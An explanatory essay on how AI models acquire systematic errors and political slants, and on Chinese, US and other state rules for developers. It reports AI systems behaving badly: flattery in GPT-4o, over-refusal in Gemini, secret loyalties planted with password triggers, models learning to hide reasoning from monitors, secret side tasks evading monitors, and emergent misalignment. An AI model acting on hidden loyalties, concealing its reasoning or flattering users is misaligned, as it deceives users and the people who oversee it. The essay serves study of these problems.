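In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosing this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a state, a company or a single executive.

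A published rule may favour its author as strongly as a secret loyalty does, but journalists, customers and regulators can read the rule and object. Kwon and colleagues argue that such pressure does not work on a secret loyalty, because whoever installs one designs it to escape notice. Finding one therefore requires technical methods.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies these loyalties by what activates them and what they make the model do. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert one particular flaw into a program when it is given a password. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to help the principal in every conversation and choose for itself how to do so. Researchers have built narrow loyalties, and auditors limited to black-box tests failed to detect them. It is not yet known whether current methods can produce a broad one.

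None of the Grok episodes clearly fits the definition of a secret loyalty. Somebody deliberately wrote the February 2025 instruction that protected Musk and Trump from criticism, but anyone could read the prompt. Kwon and colleagues use Grok 4's searches as an illustration because they favoured one person's views without any announcement. If xAI is right that nobody intended the searches, they were not a secret loyalty. Refusals that follow from China's published rules are not in themselves a secret loyalty either, even when a service disguises a particular block.

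Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 are harder to classify. According to the system card, quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic could modify the user's prompt, apply a small amount of extra tuning, or use steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction. Anthropic had disclosed the limits but did not notify users when the limits were applied. One could also dispute whether the limits served a specific actor, since restricting help with building advanced AI could both reduce danger and hinder Anthropic's competitors.

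MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic denied viral claims that it had trained Claude to sabotage developers' AI projects. A developer who gets poor code from Claude cannot easily check the denial, because deliberate flaws in code can look just like ordinary mistakes.

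## How do systematic errors arise that nobody intended?

Developers rarely explain deliberate errors in public, but they have described several accidental ones in detail. Their accounts and experiments by outside researchers show how a small fault in training can produce a systematic error.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

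A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One of these, called Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average,

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

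times as many goblins as any other response. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the web, the goblins should have been spread more evenly.

The prompt explained only part of this, because it called for playfulness but not for goblins. OpenAI had also trained its models to adopt the Nerdy style, using a reward signal made for that purpose. To see whether a reward was responsible, OpenAI compared answers its models had written during training, with and without creature words. It compared only answers to the same task, since some tasks, such as writing a fairy tale, call for goblins anyway. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets checked. This percentage shows how consistently the reward favoured creatures but not how strongly, though under the reward formula even a small bonus can have a large effect.

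The third of the mentions that came from other personalities still had to be explained. The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI tracked how often creatures appeared during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, as one would expect if training made the words more likely in general instead of teaching the model when to use them. For example, if the chance of mentioning a goblin doubles everywhere, it might go from 2% to 4% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.04% without it.

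The habit then got into the data for later training, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards playful answers, some of which happen to mention a creature. The model then writes about creatures more often, and training on some of those answers strengthens the habit further. When OpenAI searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

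OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool.

The explanation fits all of these observations, but OpenAI does not describe the most direct test, repeating the training without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. This error is also unusually easy to study, because anyone can count mentions of goblins by searching for the word. The same loop could strengthen a habit of describing a government's policies in the government's own terms, and people might take much longer to think of measuring that.

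### Several good changes that added up to flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model's flattery of users to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

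Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, while the users' ratings score it 0.5 higher. If only the primary signal counts, training discourages flattery. If the developer gives the users' ratings 40% of the weight, the difference becomes

0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02

and training slightly favours flattery, although nobody has changed the primary signal.

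Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But the model generally did well on standard tests, none of the tests required for a release measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to trust the users. Such a trial is a poor way to detect flattery because it measures whether people like the answers, and people often like flattery.

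OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's model on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company admitted putting too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

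### Corrections that reached too far

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began to generate pictures of people. Image generators learn from pictures on the web and tend to reproduce their stereotypes, so Google had tuned the system to show people of varied ethnicity and sex. That is reasonable for a request such as "a person walking a dog", but users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got some who were Black or Asian, and pictures of America's founding fathers had similar errors.

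Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launch. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, wrote in a company blog post that the tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range of people. He added that the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google had deliberately tuned the model to show a range of people, but by his account it did not intend the systematic errors on requests where history or the user's wording already determined who should be in the picture.

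A developer can also teach a model to refuse the wrong things without writing any bad examples. Anthropic found that its models too often refused requests for help with AI safety research. It traced this to an imbalance between two kinds of training data about safety, which had taught the models to refuse requests written in a certain style. Anthropic tested this explanation and found that the style itself changed the refusal rate. It then corrected the balance without adding any examples about safety research. A reviewer reading the original examples one by one might have approved all of them, because the fault was in their proportions.

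### Private reasoning in the reward process

Many models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of bad behaviour, and it can help explain an answer, as when Grok 4's reasoning showed a search for Elon Musk's opinions. It is useful only if the model has no incentive to make it look good. If training penalises a model for writing "I will cheat on this test", the model may learn either to stop cheating or to cheat without writing that down.

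Anthropic's stated policy was to avoid such rewards. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Two months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the reward process use the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). These episodes occurred disproportionately late in training, and all involved requests for long reports on subjects related to misuse.

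In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. In about 8% of the episodes used to train Claude Mythos Preview, the program that calculated the reward had access to the model's reasoning. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The February system card for Opus 4.6 mentioned only the smaller error, so the larger one had apparently gone unnoticed throughout that model's training and release.

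The problem continued in later models. According to a news item on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the exposure at 2.7% or more of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and new controls should bring it below 0.1%. The same item describes another accident, in which a fault in the data taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours that it was only supposed to flag. Anthropic said it caught and fixed this during training.

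People disagree about whether the exposure changed how the models behave. The argument for little effect is that a program that checks a spreadsheet doesn't use the reasoning, so it would give the same reward without it. But Anthropic says that in some cases the reasoning also reached reward models, which might well give a lower score to a stated plan to cheat. The company doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets.

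In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When the models reasoned at length, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. This is weak evidence about the error, because Mythos Preview is more capable in general and some of the earlier models were trained with the same error.

OpenAI made a similar mistake, which was examined more closely. During reinforcement learning (RL), or training with rewards, some graders had access to the models' chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI had built a system to detect this exposure, run it on past training and found several affected models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.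 Access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores, and a measure of how informative the reasoning was stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

Redwood, which studies the risks of misbehaving AI, largely accepted OpenAI's conclusion that there was probably little effect. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. The rest of its concern is about effects too rare to show up in averages. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then. The penalty would apply to

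0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. But Redwood thinks the training may have involved ten trillion tokens, and 15 millionths of that is still 150 million tokens. This might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, while everything OpenAI measured stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3%.

The review is evidence that the harm at OpenAI was small, but it does not establish whether the same is true at Anthropic, where the affected share was larger and the graders were different.

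### Narrow training with broad effects

In the goblin case, a reward for one personality changed all the others. Experiments have found that training can affect behavior much less closely related to what was trained. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without any warning to the user. The examples discussed only code. On a selected set of general questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, the trained model gave malicious or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o did not do this.

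A control experiment suggests why. The researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model did not become malicious, so the code itself was not the cause. The original model probably learned what kind of assistant would secretly give people dangerous code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. CrowdStrike guessed that the effect ran in the opposite direction in DeepSeek-R1, with political training making its code less secure.

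Harmless training examples can have similar effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, also from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the telegraph as a major recent invention. All the bird names in the data had once been in real use. A developer that tuned a model on old books might produce the same error without noticing, because it would have no reason to test the model's knowledge of technology.

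These experiments used data chosen to produce a striking result, whereas a commercial developer mixes such data with much other material. The first experiment also found broad effects in only a minority of answers. Still, the experiments show that errors can extend far beyond the subject of the training that caused them, so testing a model only on the subject of its latest training is not enough.

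### Traits passed from one model to another

Developers often train one model on the output of another because it is cheaper than paying people to write examples. The goblins spread partly this way, but they were visible in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a trait can spread even when the text contains no trace of it.

Researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not simply numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. When the teacher was malicious, the student sometimes gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

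The explanation is mathematical. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small change t to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. For some input, this changes the teacher's output by approximately Jt, where J is a table of how much each part of the output responds to each weight. The student now learns to imitate the teacher's output. Its first training step changes its own weights by

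s = η Jᵀ(Jt)

where η is a positive number, the step size. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes:

s · t = η |Jt|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst neither towards nor away from them. Moving towards the teacher's weights also moves the student towards the teacher's preference for owls.

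The argument applies only if teacher and student start with the same or very similar weights. In the experiments, the trait usually did not pass between models built on different base models. That limits the danger when a company trains on a competitor's output. The danger is greater within a company, which may make several versions of one pretrained model and use some to write training examples for others.

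Traits can also pass from older models to newer ones through text that people could read if they had the time. Anthropic writes that it trained Mythos Preview early on with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The oldest of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Effects of that incentive could persist in models trained years after Anthropic removed it, though Anthropic does not claim to have measured any.

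### The politics of the training text

A model can have political tendencies without any developer writing a political instruction. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of open models whose training data is public. They randomly sampled English documents from this data, excluding code and mathematics, and had two language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

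On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. The post-training data, available only for Olmo 3, contained less political text but was more lopsided, with ratios of about 4.5 and 6.3.

The classifier is itself a language model, so it might have its own political slant. On news articles labelled by people, it missed more of the left-leaning ones than the right-leaning ones, so it may have understated the imbalance toward the left. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles by the known leaning of their news sites, which required no classifier, and again found more from the left than from the right in the three pretraining collections they could check.

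They then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the stance of the data is

(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 to 1. For the models, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement in six wordings, combined these with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to every combination, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The stances of models and data had an average correlation of 0.88.

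That is high, but each correlation rests on only eight points, and for Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The pretraining collections also correlate so closely with one another (0.96 on average) that a model's opinions would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. The study therefore can't show that a model got its opinions from its pretraining documents, and Ceron and colleagues do not claim that it does. Showing this would require an experiment in which only the political content differs, like the one with scripted Chinese news and Llama 2.

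The findings make it more plausible that a chatbot could lean left without its developer intending it. The base version of Olmo 3, before any post-training, leaned in the same direction as the finished model, and different methods of filtering web text had not changed the text's general orientation. But a developer also chooses the post-training data, which was the most lopsided part of the training data. Ceron and colleagues do not argue that the two sides should get equal space, since some views may not deserve it.

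A developer can reduce such a slant once it knows about it. Anthropic noticed that its models took more account of official positions when someone asked about a country's politics in the local language than when they asked in English. It scored the answers from 1 to 10 for agreement with the government and found large gaps between languages for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Asked in Chinese whether Tibet is part of China, Sonnet 4.5 said yes and offered to talk about history or tourism, while Opus 4.5 also set out the view of the Tibetan government in exile. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.5's improvement to training aimed at making answers more consistent across languages, but the gaps grew slightly again in Opus 4.6.

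### Telling an accident from intent

The four accidents in deployed systems or their training compare as follows.

| Case | Cause | Size | Time to discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Reward for a playful style | Use of "goblin" up 175% after GPT-5.1 | Noticed within weeks, explained months later | Users and employees |
| Over-agreeable GPT-4o | Changes that together weakened the main reward | Whole update, withdrawn after four days | About three days | Users and OpenAI, after early doubts from testers |
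| Gemini's images | Correction applied too widely | Many historical pictures of people | About three weeks | Users |
| Exposed reasoning at Anthropic | Technical error in the reward process | About 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes | Not until after Opus 4.6 was released | Anthropic |

Users could see the first three errors in ordinary answers. The exposed reasoning caused no mistakes that a user would recognise, and it lasted through the training of several models. Users would be no more likely to notice if someone inside a company made a similar change on purpose.

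Asking who benefits from an error is not a very reliable way to tell whether it was deliberate. Nobody benefited from the goblins, but flattery might have helped OpenAI's business, since people return to products they enjoy. When a model defers to a government in that government's own language, the government benefits just as it would from a planted slant, yet Anthropic trained its models to do this less. An embarrassing result doesn't prove that an error was accidental either. Someone at xAI deliberately told Grok to be politically incorrect, and the company then had to apologise for what Grok wrote.

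Internal records are better evidence. OpenAI could identify the reward that favoured goblins, its purpose and the data through which the habit spread. A company accused of planting an error could use similar records in its defence. But they may not be conclusive, because the experiments with owls and insecure code show that training data can produce a trait it does not resemble. Someone could plant an error using data that looks innocent and later call the result an accident.

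Outsiders also depend on companies to report their own accidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considers Anthropic's August disclosures a good sign, assuming the company is not leaving out the worst mistakes. Thezvi would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those disclosed. A company that publishes nothing may have made more mistakes.

A developer may also discover an unintended error and choose not to correct it. Anthropic writes that it has deliberately left certain unwanted behaviours alone, such as whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. It says it has not studied the causes well enough to fix them properly, and that a hasty fix might only hide the problem from its tests. That decision is defensible, but the company is then knowingly releasing models that may show these behaviours.

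## What do governments demand of model developers?

A developer that finds a slant in its model can usually decide whether to correct it. Governments can limit that choice by controlling which models reach the public, choosing which ones their agencies buy, or making certain answers legally risky. China's government requires companies to register models before release and has published numerical tests for them. Since July 2025, the US government has used its purchasing power and consumer law to influence developers.

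### China's registration system

The Interim Measures of July 2023 require Chinese services to uphold "core socialist values", but their wording is abstract. One clause, for example, calls for "effective measures" to make generated content more accurate and reliable. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, describes registration as the most important tool for enforcing the Interim Measures. To register, a company submits documents explaining how it complies, and officials test the model themselves before the public can use it.

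The details are in a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, as did universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

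An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of socialist core values, including inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining social stability, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine risks concern discrimination, five are commercial violations such as breach of copyright, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Developers in most countries try to prevent many of these risks. However, the group on socialist core values is much broader, and its last item covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit.

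Under the rules, a company must first sample each source of training text, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the first 29 risks. The company repeats the check after collection. Because a source can be a whole web domain, the company may have to exclude an entire newspaper when 6% of its articles contain unacceptable material. The company then filters the text from the remaining sources.

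The standard instructs companies to combine foreign and domestic text "reasonably", without giving a ratio. It does not require them to train on a state-approved collection, although such collections exist. The Cybersecurity Association of China, which works under the internet regulator, released one of about 50 billion tokens in December 2023. That is less than 1% of the amount used in the main part of Olmo 3's pretraining, so such a collection can supplement web text but not replace it.

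### The tests

A second appendix describes how to check compliance.

| What the company checks | Minimum amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
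| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

A Chinese model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the test questions drawn from a bank of 2,000. It must also refuse at least 95% of those drawn from a separate bank, which can have as few as 500 questions and has to cover only the political and discrimination risks.

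The company also compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with 200 or more for each political risk and 100 or more for each kind of discrimination. It updates the keywords at least weekly and the question banks at least monthly.

The questions that a model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. Under the main text of the standard, a model may refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal or unhealthy content. A company therefore can't comply by making its model refuse everything about Chinese politics. The model has to discuss the political system without harming the national image. The standard doesn't demand praise, but a favourable answer is the safest way to meet both requirements. If companies follow the standard closely, their models may refuse fewer questions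 but give more slanted answers.

Some of the requirements work against systematic errors. Companies have to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. They also have to make answers more accurate, although the standard measures accuracy partly by agreement with "mainstream perception".

### How far China enforces this

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, so it is not legally binding in itself. Both appendices are "for reference", although the 5% limit and the 90% pass mark also appear in the main text. Georgetown University's CSET, which published the English translation in 2026, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

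Bit Wise, writing about the 2024 draft, found reasons to expect both lax and strict enforcement. Companies run the tests themselves, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that they could train on forbidden data and conceal it. Chinese lawyers said the rules on tracing data were hard to enforce. The tests also did not require anyone to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer. But a company needs official approval, and the regulator's own tests are probably more rigorous. NetEase, which sells compliance services, reported that provincial regulators often demanded higher scores than the draft. It advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to aim for a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%.

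Aiming for a 97% refusal rate makes sense even if officials apply the published standard of 95%. On a test of 300 questions that a model should refuse, it passes if it answers no more than 15. A model with a 95% chance of refusing each question will answer 15 on average and has only about a 57% chance of passing. At 97%, it will answer nine on average and has about a 98% chance of passing. A company that needs to pass will therefore train its model to refuse more often than the standard requires.

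Companies have asked for looser rules. In April 2024, Alibaba argued for fewer controls on training data and more on output, to leave room for technical development. This change would also suit companies that already rely on filters around the model, like the five that Ablove and colleagues studied.

### What the US government will buy

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 July 2025, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The second condition bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

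The government argues that it is removing a bias that developers put into their models. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founding fathers in pictures, which matches what Google's Gemini did in 2024. Another is a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its only example of an ideological dogma, and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it.

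The White House's Office of Management and Budget turned the two conditions into contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every new federal contract for a language model must include these terms, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where feasible. The vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased output. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the model.

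An agency may ask for more, depending on how it plans to use the model. It can ask about system prompts, filters, training abroad and the results of tests for political bias, for which OMB suggests paired prompts. But the guidance contains no pass mark, list of forbidden subjects or required answers, and OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights. The guidance does not bind agencies that use models under free open-source licences. It also does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

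In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for applying the terms to its own purchases. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. China's system also lets vendors evaluate themselves, but Chinese officials test the models too.

### The consumer-law approach

The 2025 order said that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, a second order, in December 2025, called for a federal disclosure standard for AI models and for legislation to override conflicting state laws. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, to explain when a state law that alters a model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

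The FTC responded with the proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), which it opened to public comment until 31 July. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the argument behind it. The FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to carry out users' requests accurately, so customers reasonably expect this. On this reasoning, a company that secretly steers its model towards some other objective illegally misleads its customers.

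The FTC, as quoted by TechFreedom (2026), adds that truth and accuracy are often "implicit objectives" of a request. For example, a user who asks when a war began does not need to say that the date should be correct.

The theory covers deliberate systematic errors but not random ones. An invented fact that results from technical limits is not deceptive in itself, though a company could break the law by misrepresenting how often its model invents things. A company can also keep its slant if it discloses it prominently and persistently enough to change what customers expect, which a line in the terms of service may not do. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that the agency's earlier AI work dealt largely with exaggerated claims about what products could do.

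The dispute is clearest in Colorado. The state's original AI law required measures against algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement, which takes effect in January 2027, covers systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The FTC worries that a developer facing liability for discriminatory results will alter its model's output without telling users. Companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses could then violate federal law, Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) says Colorado's law "appears to coerce" companies into serving the state's ideological objectives.

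Suppose a model that screens loan applications recommends fewer loans for one ethnic group, and the developer adjusts it to narrow the gap. The adjustment adds an error if the original predictions were accurate, but it may remove one if they reflected past discrimination by lenders. Someone has to decide which is the case before calling either version biased.

### Removing a bias or defining one

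Three American advocacy groups want the FTC to withdraw its proposal. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026), they argue that no unaltered model exists for a developer to return to. Pretraining text reflects only some uses of language, and post-training always involves choices about which answers are better. A single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but they think calling a whole language model "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine accurate.

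They also argue that the proposal is one-sided. Its examples of distortion include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, adds that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The three groups warn that a later administration could use the same power against answers about climate science or vaccines. They compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer, which they believe the US Constitution forbids.

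The critics are right that a government that enforces accuracy must choose a reference, and that its choice can be wrong. The groups point out that America's public health agency now says the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. A World Health Organization committee concluded from 31 studies and five meta-analyses that vaccines do not cause autism. If a developer trained its model on the committee's conclusion, an official might think it had introduced an error, even if most scientists thought it had corrected one.

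But not every complaint about bias is an attempt to control opinion. Gemini's pictures of founding fathers were wrong by any ordinary standard. The three groups also accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company sells a product as one thing and secretly designs it to do another. They think the government may well be entitled to choose what it buys, but they mainly object to letting officials decide which answers count as ideological. CyberScoop reports that even ideological allies of the administration feared the proposal would enable political censorship of AI output.

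The proposal would also have limited legal force. The three groups note that policy statements do not bind anyone, and cite the case of Comcast, a cable company. America's communications regulator published principles for internet providers in 2005 and tried to enforce them against Comcast in 2008, but a court threw out the order. Still, a company might change its model to avoid an investigation, even one it would eventually win.

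### India and the European Union

India's technology ministry briefly tried something closer to licensing. In an advisory of 1 March 2024, it told platforms that their AI models must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections. It also told companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models to Indian users. Two weeks later, after criticism from the industry, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the need for permission and asked companies to label such models, but kept the duty to avoid bias.

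The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates how developers work. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, such as the one Anthropic released for Claude Opus 5. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. They have to judge which answers would harm a democratic process, since the act doesn't specify what a model should say about any politician or event.

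### Five ways to apply pressure

These demands differ in what a company can lose and in who is affected.

| Means | Example | What the company risks | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Registration in China | The right to offer the model to the public | The standard, but not the keywords or test questions |
| Purchasing | The US order of July 2025 | Federal contracts and the cost of removal | The contract rules, but not necessarily the vendor's answers |
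| Liability | Colorado's AI law | Lawsuits over discrimination | The statute and the court cases |
| Investigation | The FTC's proposal | Legal costs and changes to the product | The proposal and any case the agency brings |
| Private request | A call from an official | Whatever the company fears | Nothing, unless someone reveals it |

Licensing is the strongest of these because a company that refuses loses the whole market. Purchasing rules formally apply only to the models the government buys, and a company can turn down the contract. Whether they affect anyone else depends on how the developer complies. If the developer writes a separate system prompt for federal agencies, other customers are unaffected. If it changes post-training, everyone who uses that model gets the change, including people in other countries.

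Liability and investigation usually come after release and involve courts, so a company can contest the demand. They can also conflict. A developer in Colorado could face a discrimination claim if it leaves its model unchanged and an FTC inquiry if it alters the output without telling users.

### Why vague rules lead to extra caution

Suppose a company earns b from answering a question, there is a probability q that an official will object to the answer, and an objection costs the company F. If refusing costs nothing, the company gains from answering only when

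b > qF, or q < b / F

If an answer is worth one cent and an objection costs $100,000, the company should refuse whenever the chance of an objection is above one in ten million. Under a precise rule, that chance is close to zero for everything the rule allows, so the company has to refuse only what the rule forbids. Under a vague rule, many lawful answers carry a small risk. If the rule prohibits 10 answers out of 1,000, but another 200 each have a 1% chance of drawing an objection, the company will refuse all 210.

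Companies whose models refuse too many questions lose users, which may be one reason why Doubao blocked far fewer questions than Baidu-Chat did under the same national rules. China's limit on unnecessary refusals also discourages them, but it applies to questions that the company chooses itself. A company can also avoid trouble by giving a bland or favourable answer, which users are less likely to notice than a refusal.

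Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) describe a February 2024 review of six leading AI systems, which found that companies' broad and vague usage rules often led to undue restrictions on speech. By April 2025, some models had become more open. The companies set these rules themselves, so the review does not measure the effect of any law.

The American proposal is vague as well. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line on what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw". Arnold & Porter warn that any perceived bias could be grounds for an inquiry, even into a company that only adapts another developer's model. It's also unclear whether telling users that a model follows anti-discrimination law would be enough disclosure. A cautious company might remove anything an official could call ideological, including accurate statements about discrimination. The FTC would probably reply that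 companies can avoid this by being open about what their models are designed to do.

### What the public can see

Anyone can read the Chinese standard, the American orders and the comments on the FTC's proposal. The public sees much less of how officials and companies apply these rules to a particular model. According to Bit Wise, a Chinese company gives the authorities its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its instructions for data labelers. These documents would show in detail which subjects are sensitive, but they go to the authorities rather than the public. Regular updates also allow the keyword list to follow new censorship directives that the public may never hear about.

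American vendors likewise give their documents to the agency that buys the model. The agency may ask about changes made to comply with regulations from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which could reveal a change made for China, the European Union or Colorado. The guidance has no matching question about changes made for the federal government, and it doesn't require agencies to publish the answers.

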